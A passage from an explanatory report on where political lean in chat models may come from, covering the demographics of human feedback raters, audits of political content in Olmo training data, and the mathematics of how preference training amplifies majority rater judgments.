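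The method then goes through these results from the most lopsided to the closest, keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. If most people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, for instance, the method would drop the closest of the three results. In the example, none of the results conflict, so the merged order is A, B, C, which no longer shows that one volunteer in three preferred the reply opposing an increase.

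A small number of volunteers contributed a large share of the messages, which probably gives their interests and values extra weight. Publicity also affected who joined. After prominent figures in Spanish-speaking AI circles promoted the project, Spanish became its second most common language.

The organisers advertised a survey on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, and got 270 replies. They report that 89.1% of contributors identified as male and that the median age was 26. Their discussion of the results also mentions education, motives and familiarity with AI, but not politics.

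About 2% of the volunteers replied. The sample included only people who used Discord, saw the announcement and chose to answer, and active contributors were probably more likely to do so. It therefore can't be relied on to estimate the share of men to within about four percentage points, as a random sample of 270 could.

The survey is still strong evidence that most of the volunteers were men. Even if everyone else had been only half as likely to reply as men were, men would have made up about 80% of the volunteers. A result about politics would have depended far more on who replied. Suppose that 60% of the replies had come from people on the left. If they had been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would have made up only 43% of the volunteers. The survey also counted each respondent once, however many messages that person had written, so even a perfect survey of the volunteers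 would not have shown how the messages were divided by their writers' politics.

Kilcher and colleagues gave political questionnaires to a model trained on the volunteers' data. Its answers were more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, though the researchers called this result very preliminary. The two models also differed in base model and training, so the volunteers may not explain the difference in answers.

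### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to study how much it matters who gives the feedback. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They tried to match the British and American participants to the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so that people would apply their own standards.

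They also linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They asked about age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency and country, but not about political views, even though the dataset was designed to collect arguments about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Participants' politics show up only indirectly, as when one answered the gender question with a complaint about "wokery". Researchers could guess other participants' politics from their conversations or their short descriptions of their values, but some guesses would be wrong.

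The available surveys describe quite different groups:

| Dataset | People surveyed | Male | Under 35 | With a degree | Living in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | 50% | 74% | 89% | 17% (by nationality) |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 54% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| OpenAssistant | 270 of over 13,500 | 89% | median age 26 | not stated | not stated |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 51% | 50% | 59% | 26% |

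PRISM also offers some evidence on how far people's values affect their ratings. After each conversation, participants used sliders from 1 to 100 to rate possible reasons for preferring their favourite answer. The average score was 67 for reflecting their values or cultural perspective, 79 for being factual, and about 83 each for being well written and being helpful. So people reported that their values mattered, but less than quality did, even though about 60% of the conversations were about values or controversies. They may not have known their own reasons, though, since someone who agrees with an argument may also find it better written.

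The topics people asked about also varied somewhat with their backgrounds. Older participants discussed elections more than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But Kirk and colleagues found that only 11% of the links they tested between personal traits and topics were statistically significant, and people of many backgrounds contributed to every topic.

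### Meta's Community Alignment dataset

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, mostly by researchers at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to answer a survey. A separate group of people in the same five countries provided the 233,319 comparisons in the project's preference dataset, Community Alignment.

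Each person in the survey saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. Three answers were hand-picked, with one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a standard answer from one of Meta's Llama models. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. These scales correlate with common political divides but do not measure left and right directly.

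People's preferences varied widely within every country, while nearly all of the 21 language models answering the same requests in English leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

This limits what even a perfectly representative group of raters can contribute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, but if both answers on offer are secular, a religious rater can only choose the better secular one, and the dataset will record a preference for secular comfort. When the researchers had models write four answers to the same request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this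 to 60%, so they used this prompt to build Community Alignment.

The dataset also lets researchers see where raters disagree, which datasets with only one rater per item can't show. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation.

YouGov matched its participants to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Zhang and colleagues describe the people who compared answers for the dataset as balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Neither list includes party or ideology, so a group could meet all these targets and still lean left or right.

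### Public voting sites

On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These sites collect many votes cheaply, but the voters are self-selected. Kirk and colleagues describe them as a narrow community focused on coding and other practical tasks, and make the same criticism of WildChat, one of Olmo 3's sources. Neither Chatbot Arena nor WildChat collected its users' demographics or political views.

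Kirk and colleagues compared the models' rankings in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, while some open models, such as the small Zephyr-7B, ranked much higher. This could be because different people were judging. But PRISM's participants also asked more about controversial subjects, on which Zephyr did particularly well, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who voted.

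### The politics of crowdwork platforms

When researchers lack data on the raters themselves, they often rely on what they know about the platforms. Political scientists have studied Mechanical Turk for years because they recruit people there for experiments. *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, 2012) found that American workers on the platform were more liberal and more Democratic than respondents to high-quality national surveys. *Are Samples Drawn from Mechanical Turk Valid for Research on Political Ideology?* (Clifford, Jewell and Waggoner, 2015) found that liberals on the platform also held more liberal views than liberals elsewhere.

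In a more recent sample of 200 Mechanical Turk workers, 46% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans. By comparison, the two parties' candidates finished less than two percentage points apart in the 2024 presidential election. The older studies found a lean in the same direction. Even if the 200 were a random sample of the platform's workers, the true gap between Democrats and Republicans could be anywhere from about 6 to 30 points.

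Matching participants to the census does not remove a political lean. PRISM's American participants roughly resembled the US population in age, ethnicity and gender, but people who do online studies for money may have different politics from other Americans in the same groups.

Using platform averages to describe a particular group of raters is riskier still. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), for example, did not record who its raters were and instead quoted general figures for Mechanical Turk from 2018 (75% American, 16% Indian and 51% male). Those figures would have been badly wrong for Anthropic's workers, who were all in the United States.

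A small group of workers can differ greatly from the rest of its platform by chance alone. About 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's early data. If 20 people were drawn at random from a pool that is 46% Democratic and 28% Republican, there would be nine Democrats and five or six Republicans on average, but Republicans would equal or outnumber Democrats in roughly one draw in five. Anthropic also favored people who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations rather than choosing at random, and its select workers differed from the others in age and ethnicity. Platform averages are an even weaker guide to OpenAI's contractors, who came from Upwork and Scale AI and mostly lived outside the United States.

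### Age and education are weak substitutes

Most rater surveys report age and education. Younger and more educated Americans are more likely to vote Democratic, and commentators often treat young, educated raters as left-wing, but the correlation is too weak to predict much about a small group's politics.

If 57% of graduates and 43% of non-graduates vote for the left, which is close to the pattern in recent American elections, then the left gets about 49% of the vote when 40% of voters are graduates. Among Anthropic's select workers, 71% had a degree, so at the same rates 53% of them would vote for the left. In a group of 28, that four-point difference is about one person.

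The traits can also suggest opposite political leanings. OpenAssistant's volunteers were young, which in the United States suggests they lean left, but also overwhelmingly male, which suggests they lean right. Many of OpenAI's respondents came from countries such as the Philippines and Bangladesh, where American voting patterns don't indicate how people lean.

### When workers use chatbots

A rater's politics matter less if a language model is doing the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they paid to summarise texts used a language model. That was early in ChatGPT's history, and workers may be more tempted to use a model for summarising than for choosing between two answers, which takes less effort. The more recent survey by Velutharambath and colleagues counted researchers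 who had noticed model-written text, not workers who had produced it, so it does not give a comparable rate.

The large datasets were only partially checked for chatbot-written text. The OpenAssistant organisers banned volunteers whom they caught pasting in ChatGPT's answers, and deleted messages with phrases such as "as a large language model". They accepted that some ChatGPT text would remain. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use chatbots and said they would not pay anyone who did. They read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that people had written all of them. Even if every judgment was right, a sample of that size could miss chatbot use in up to about 3% of the texts.

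Chatbot use is harder to detect in ratings than in written text, because a worker who asks ChatGPT which of two answers is better submits only a click. If many workers do this, a dataset that looks like human feedback will partly contain ChatGPT's preferences, and a survey of the workers' politics would not reveal the chatbot's influence.

### What companies disclose

In the early 2020s, several AI companies published demographic tables for their raters. Kirk and colleagues compared five such studies, by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Their comparison covers gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and country of residence, but not politics. Google also published figures in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on one of its early chatbots, and acknowledged that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Some of the paper's figures counted volunteers once for each time they took part.

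Companies have since become less open. A 2024 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, had to use the InstructGPT survey to describe OpenAI's raters because the company had disclosed little about them since. The paper suggests that feedback has become much more diverse now that ChatGPT users in 193 countries can provide it. But the number of countries does not show who gives feedback, how much each person gives, or how OpenAI uses it.

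Neither Chalkidis's audit nor AIAL's review of Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 showed any sign of a reversal in 2025 and 2026. Meta described in some detail the people behind Community Alignment, a public dataset for researchers, but that description does not show who rates answers for the company's own products.

Companies have reason to be careful about asking workers how they vote, since workers might fear losing their jobs over the answer and hiring by party could be illegal in some places. OpenAI dealt with a similar concern in 2020 by making its demographic survey optional and anonymous, and telling workers that the results would not affect hiring or firing. A company could ask about politics in the same way and publish the totals, ideally weighted by how many judgments each person made.

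## Political content of the datasets

Some researchers have looked for political content in the data directly, instead of inferring it from the contributors. There is too much to read by hand, so they mostly use language models to label it. The broadest such audit, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Tanise Ceron and colleagues, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset it sampled, with the widest margins in post-training data. However, language models wrote most of that post-training data, so the audit is weak evidence about crowdsourcing. A separate audit found that human raters mostly rewarded things other than a political side.

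### How the audit worked

Ceron and colleagues first posted their results for OLMo 2 in September 2025. The current version of the paper covers its successor, Olmo 3, whose developers have released the data from every stage of training. It also covers the pre-training data of the older models Falcon 2 and Pythia, which the researchers chose because their datasets do not overlap with Olmo's.

The researchers drew a random sample of documents from each dataset, excluding the code and maths parts. In the SFT data, a document was a whole conversation, including the user's side. Two open language models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. The researchers told the models to consider the document's wording, its positions and which aspects of an issue it emphasised or left out. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled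 it neutral, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label, because Gemma had done better on a test set of news articles.

They also used a language model to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. They then tested the trained models' positions on the same policies with 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, which people use to see which party they agree with. Finally, they compared the two sets of results to see, for example, whether a model tended to agree with statements in favour of environmental protection when most of the documents about it were in favour.

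### A small share of the data, with a left lean

Most training text has no political slant. On average, the classifier labelled about 5.4% of the pre-training documents and about 2.5% of the post-training documents as left or right. Of the 144,927 documents in the SFT data, it labelled 3,289 as left and 523 as right, which together make up 2.6%. The SFT data therefore had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, compared with about 4.5 in the DPO data and between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pre-training datasets.

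Slanted documents probably make up a smaller share of the full SFT data, because the sample left out code and maths. Those subjects account for about 28% of the prompts that *Olmo 3* lists for the chat model's SFT stage. If none of those prompts are political, slanted documents make up about 1.9% of the full data, or roughly 40,000 examples.

The labels record only a document's political slant, so an even-handed answer to the minimum-wage question would count as neutral, just like a pancake recipe. When the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, but 658 documents were mainly about government and elections. The ratio of 6.3 therefore describes only the documents that take a side. It doesn't show how often the example answers to political questions were balanced, which matters a great deal for a chatbot.

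The lean also varies by issue. The audit gives detailed counts for OLMo 2, whose results were similar. For each policy, this table shows the share of documents with a clear stance that took the side the researchers code as left:

| Left-coded position | Pre-training (Dolma) | SFT | DPO | SFT documents with a stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a larger welfare state | 77% | 92% | 89% | 196 |
| For an open foreign policy | 62% | 86% | 80% | 84 |
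| For more environmental protection | 80% | 97% | 95% | 313 |
| For a liberal society | 79% | 97% | 93% | 1,509 |
| Against "law and order" policies | 58% | 69% | 61% | 166 |
| Against free-market policies | 76% | 71% | 77% | 152 |
| Against spending restraint | 78% | 77% | 89% | 73 |
| Against tighter migration limits | 59% | 84% | 68% | 104 |

The SFT data leaned further left than the web text, mostly on social issues, the environment, welfare, foreign policy and migration. It leaned no further left on free markets and spending. Olmo 3's datasets followed much the same pattern. The SFT data contained significantly stronger stances than the pre-training data on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data did on three.

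More than half of the stances in OLMo 2's SFT data concern a "liberal society", which the researchers define as civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Many of these documents may be safety training. One of the main topics among the slanted documents in Olmo 3's SFT data has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which an assistant typically uses when it declines to joke about an ethnic group. About 5% of Olmo 3's SFT prompts come from datasets built to teach safe behaviour. If the classifier labels such refusals as left-leaning, part of the ratio comes from the developers' decisions about harmful content rather than from views on taxes or health care. The audit does not separate these refusals from documents that express views on policy.

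The lean in the pre-training data comes from the web documents themselves, not from contributors or raters. In OLMo 2's web text, left-leaning documents came more often from established news outlets, especially The Guardian and HuffPost, while right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and from sites such as Townhall and FreeRepublic.

### How far labelling errors could change the ratio

In a test on American news articles, the classifier correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, and it mistook most of the others for neutral. If it missed documents at the same rates in the SFT data, the data would contain about 3,289 / 0.59 = 5,575 left-leaning documents and 523 / 0.75 = 697 right-leaning ones. The left-to-right ratio would then be 8.0 instead of 6.3, so this error makes the data look less left-leaning than they are.

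The opposite error, labelling a neutral document left or right, could change the ratio in either direction. Because neutral documents are so common, even a tiny error rate has a large effect. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the neutral documents in the SFT sample as left, they would make up about 1,400 of the 3,289 documents labelled left, and the ratio without them would be about 3.6. If it instead labelled 0.2% of them as right, they would make up more than half of the 523 documents labelled right, and the ratio without them would be nearly 14.

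Nobody knows how often neutral documents in the datasets were labeled left or right. Among the news articles, each of the two models mislabeled about one in ten neutral ones this way. The rate must be far lower in the SFT data, where only 2.6% of all documents received either label, presumably because a recipe is easier to recognize as neutral than a report about Congress. But Ceron and colleagues tested this kind of error only on news, since their second test set, drawn from web text, contained no neutral documents.

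There are some signs that the errors lean towards labelling text as left. The instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning wording, but that is the tax's legal name in the United States. The OLMo 2 version of the audit used a single Llama model as its classifier, which labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left and 5.5% as right, a ratio of about 2.6. The audit found left-to-right ratios between 2.3 and 3.1 in the pre-training datasets. Such errors could have produced similar ratios from text with no slant, but they would not explain the ratio of about 12 in OLMo 2's SFT data.

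As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted the documents from known left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the documents they could match to an outlet came from left-leaning ones. This offers limited reassurance, because their list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% would have come from the left. They describe the check as independent of the classifier, but they also say they restricted it to documents the classifier had labelled as left or right. They could not run it on the post-training data, which come without web addresses.

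These problems cast more doubt on the size of the lean than on its direction. Errors would have to be frequent and heavily one-sided to turn an even split in the SFT data into a ratio of 6.3 to 1. They could much more easily produce the pre-training ratio of 1.66 to 1.

### What the correlation can show

The models' stances closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly across the eight issues, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These are the individual results:

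| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 (pre-training) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 (later pre-training) | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final chat model | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb (pre-training) | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
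| Pythia | The Pile (pre-training) | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Many of Pythia's answers were invalid, and its result is not statistically significant. The intervals are wide because each correlation is computed from only eight points, one for each policy issue.

The wording of the issues also inflates the correlations. Support counts as left on four of them, such as a larger welfare state, and as right on the other four, such as tighter migration limits. A left-leaning dataset and a left-leaning model will therefore both score high on the first four and low on the rest, and their scores will correlate strongly even if they lean furthest left on different issues.

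The OLMo 2 counts show how large this effect can be. Across the eight issues, the share of documents that support each policy in the main pre-training dataset correlates at 0.93 with the share in the SFT data. The correlation falls to 0.45 when the comparison uses the share of documents on the left-coded side, as in the earlier table. The two datasets lean the same way on the issues, but they are much less alike in which issues have the strongest lean. Comparing models with their data on the left-coded share would be a better test of whether models pick up their positions issue by issue.

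Even a perfect match would not show that the data caused the model's stances, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. A particular problem is that the datasets all contain similar political positions. The pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one will match almost any of them. Olmo 3's developers did not use RefinedWeb, for example, but the base model's stances must still correlate with RefinedWeb's at about 0.75 or more, given how closely RefinedWeb matches Dolma 3 and Dolma 3 matches the base model. A strong correlation with the SFT data is equally poor evidence that the SFT data caused the model's stances, since the base model already leaned in the same direction.

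It is also hard to say in advance which stage should matter more. OLMo 2's main pre-training collection was about 16,000 times the size of its SFT data and had a larger share of slanted text. But the SFT data were more one-sided and came later, as answers for the model to imitate. Olmo 3 is more complicated because its developers started the chat model's SFT stage from a version they had already fine-tuned on a separate set of examples with written-out reasoning, so the version "after SFT" reflects two rounds of example answers.

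The audit supports a narrower conclusion, that post-training cannot be the only source of the Olmo 3 chat model's left lean, because the web text and the base model both leaned left on most issues before post-training began. The post-training data leaned further left, which is consistent with Rozado's finding that chat models give more left-leaning answers than base models.

### How much of the post-training data people wrote

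Crowdworkers can explain the ratio of 6.3 only if they wrote a good part of the data. The breakdown in *Olmo 3* shows that they did not. Three of the SFT sources consist largely of answers that people wrote:

- OpenAssistant, with 7,132 examples.
- Aya, a multilingual collection by volunteers, with 99,987.
- FLAN, a set of older research datasets that its creators rewrote as instructions, with 89,981.

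Together they make up about 9% of the 2.15 million examples. Other sources may also include some human answers, but the developers used language models to write the great majority.

Even the 9% overstates how much people could have contributed to the audited lean. The audit covered only English, so it would have missed most of Aya. Many FLAN answers are a word or a phrase, such as a label for whether a film review is positive. That leaves OpenAssistant as the main source of free-form English answers from people. If its conversations are slanted as often as those in the whole sample, about 190 of its 7,132 lean left or right. The true number could be several times higher and still be a very small part of the total.

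People had a larger role in the prompts. Human sources supplied about 23% of the SFT prompts, including the questions that chatbot users contributed through WildChat. The audit labelled whole conversations, so a user's angry question about landlords could have caused a conversation to be labelled left-leaning even if the answer was neutral. The audit gives a single figure for the whole SFT collection, so it doesn't show whether WildChat's users or OpenAssistant's volunteers leaned left or right.

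The same four sources supplied about 21% of the DPO prompts, but models wrote all the answers and no human rater compared them. The number of left-leaning documents is also a poor measure of this stage's political effect, because a pair whose answers both argue for a higher minimum wage looks left-leaning but does little to push the model left.

Olmo 3's developers wanted the chosen and rejected answers in their preference data to differ in quality. When they first used better models to write the answers, the data stopped improving the chat model, probably because the chosen and rejected answers were both good. They then included answers from weak models in each set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. If the weak models happen to have different politics from the strong ones, training would pass on some of the difference. Checking this would require labelling the political content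 of the chosen and rejected answers separately.

### What human raters rewarded

The best audit of data in which people made the choices is *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026). They looked for features that distinguished the winning answers from the losing ones, without choosing those features in advance. Their seven datasets include Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, PRISM, Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and votes on Reddit. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

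For each pair of answers, the researchers turned both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks these differences down into a few recurring features. Each dataset had 32 features, of which about four applied to a typical pair. A language model described each feature from five pairs in which the feature was strong, and another model checked the description against 300 more pairs. The researchers dropped features whose descriptions failed this check.

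The last step was to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices:

chance that answer A wins = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant. If β is positive, answers with more of the feature won more often than answers of the same length with less of it. The model includes a length term because raters often prefer longer answers, and without it any feature more common in long answers would look popular.

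The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its answers differ, from the preferences its raters expressed. In PRISM, answers on subjects such as abortion differed mainly in whether the model engaged with the question. The answers in Community Alignment, whose creators had asked a model for answers with diverse values, differed more in content.

These are some of the features that bear on politics, with the change in an answer's chance of winning in percentage points:

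| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change | Pairs in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Addresses a question about abortion with real information | +11 | 4% |
| PRISM | Discusses religion neutrally | +9 | 6% |
| PRISM | Avoids inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
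| Chatbot Arena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Promotes traditional, cautious choices | +17 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

PRISM is the most relevant of these datasets because its creators asked participants to raise controversial subjects. Its raters preferred balanced answers that engaged with the subject, and they marked down firm opinions and evasion. None of the features that Movva and colleagues list for PRISM involves siding with the left or the right. A model trained on these choices might therefore learn to discuss abortion at length and set out both positions. Tam found similar behavior in Llama's chat version.

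The descriptions are only rough summaries, though, and some conflict. Another PRISM feature, which combines avoiding personal opinions with a neutral and informational tone, made an answer 8 points less likely to be preferred, even though raters favored neutral language elsewhere.

None of the features listed for Chatbot Arena or Anthropic's data concerns a political position either, but this does not rule out a political preference in those datasets. With only 32 features, the method can miss a difference that appears in one pair in a hundred. It also uses the answers without the prompts, so it may not detect a tendency to agree with left-wing statements in particular. On Chatbot Arena, the features achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but on Anthropic's data they achieved only 30%, which leaves most of those raters' predictable preferences unexplained.

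Community Alignment shows why it is risky to use raters' politics to predict which answers they will reward. About three-quarters of its raters placed themselves in the centre or on the left, but answers that emphasised sustainability did very badly. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. One person who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event preferred an answer about a classic black tuxedo to one that recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. A beginner who wanted to build a website preferred basic advice to a suggestion about hosting companies that use renewable energy.

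A reward model trained on these choices might learn to give low scores to environmental arguments in general, including in answers about climate policy, where they are relevant. Movva and colleagues warn of this but did not test it. If it happened, a mostly centrist and left-leaning group of raters would have pushed a model to the right on the environment because of the answers they had to choose from.

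The raters' own politics made some difference. Community Alignment is unusual in recording its raters' politics, so Movva and colleagues could check whether the effect of each feature varied between political groups. It did for five features, including an emphasis on sustainability and, most clearly, offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. They report the statistical significance of these differences, but not their size or which group preferred what. Raters from different countries also disagreed about sustainability, and the feature that divided individual raters most was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points.

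## How preference training combines the judgments of raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even when raters disagreed about it. In theory, training a model on these scores can make it almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives doesn't necessarily prevent this.

### From choices to answers

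Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For a prompt x and two answers, A and B, it predicts:

chance that a rater picks A = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a gap of 0.62 in A's favour gives 65%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, so if a share p of the judgments favours A, the gap becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

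RLHF then looks for the chat model with the highest value of

average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it was before this stage, usually the product of SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The positive number β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the chat model could exploit errors in the reward model.

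This problem has a known solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. It equals the starting model's probability for that answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) scales the probabilities of all possible answers so that they add up to 1. DPO trains toward the same solution.

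With only two possible answers, dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z(x). Replacing the gap in scores with ln(p/(1 − p)) then gives

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

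### A politically mixed pool of raters

Suppose that A cautiously supports a higher minimum wage, B cautiously opposes one, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. Of the raters, 70% are liberal and 30% conservative, and A appeals to 80% of the liberals and 30% of the conservatives. The share of judgments for A is

p = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

With β = 0.1, the odds of A after training are (0.65/0.35)^10, or about 488 to 1. The model gives answer A 99.8% of the time, although raters chose the other answer in 35% of their judgments.

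If the developer replaces this pool with one split evenly between liberals and conservatives, p falls to 0.55. The odds are then (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model still gives answer A 88% of the time.

| Liberals in the pool | Judgments for A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
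| 30% | 45% | 45% | 12% |

The even pool produces a lopsided model because the liberals in this example agree with each other more than the conservatives do. A pool with 40% liberals would balance this question. But if conservatives were more united than liberals on another question, such as immigration, balancing that one would take a liberal majority, so no single pool would balance both.

The makeup of the rater pool still matters a great deal. When raters are split almost evenly, a few extra raters on one side can shift the model much more than they shift the count of judgments.

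### Preference collapse and the starting model

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained model almost entirely ignores a minority's preference. A small β can cause this. They calculate that with β = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer gets a probability above 99%. They also point to the near-certain answers that Santurkar and colleagues got from OpenAI's models, though we cannot tell from the formula alone whether preference training caused them.

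Their main concern is a starting model that already favours one answer. Because the formula multiplies by the starting probabilities, an answer that the model never gave before training will never appear afterwards, however much raters like it. If the model gives A 80% of the time and the raters split evenly, it will still give A 80% of the time after training. If 55% of judgments favour A, the figure rises to 97%, compared with 88% from an even start. A left lean in the base model or from SFT could therefore survive a neutral set of comparisons.

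Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their starting model, Meta's Llama 2 7B. It usually assigned one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much closer to even. They suspect that this is partly due to length, since every extra word lowers an answer's probability. If so, much of the imbalance in the starting model is unrelated to opinions.

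### How far the example carries over

The formula describes a fully optimised model that can represent any set of probabilities. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the model closer to where it started.

It also assumes that the score gaps match the raters' odds. OpenAI usually had one person judge each comparison, so its reward model had to infer from similar prompts how much raters would agree. Xiao and colleagues note that if a reward model gets the gaps wrong, β may partly correct the error, which would make β's distorting effect smaller. The scores also don't come from the raters alone. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data and found that the models' values still differed according to the base model.

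The effect can persist when there are more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% choose education and job training, 15% choose a universal basic income and 10% choose lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores matched those shares and the starting model gave each answer the same probability, training with β = 0.1 would raise the probability of the minimum wage answer to more than 99.9%.

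But a chat model can also write an answer that sets out both sides. If 65% of judgments favour that answer over any one-sided one, then by the same arithmetic the model will almost always give the balanced answer. PRISM's participants tended to prefer balanced answers, so this sharpening might help explain why Llama's chat version takes sides so much less than its base version.

The example also assumes that raters choose between political positions. They rarely did in the popular datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, so training had little majority political preference to amplify.

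### Hidden context and the Borda count

With many answers, each answer's score depends on how it did against all the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful answer. They proved that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of judgments it wins against the alternatives.

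The Borda count does not measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time and leaves poorer students without information they may need to afford college.

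Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the answers' average value to people from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if the disagreement amounts to the same kind of random noise for every answer, the ranking normally comes out right. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it would favour whoever holds the most extreme ones.

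The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. Suppose raters compare three answers on the minimum wage:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Supportive | Balanced | Opposed |
| 32% | Balanced | Supportive | Opposed |
| 20% | Opposed | Balanced | Supportive |

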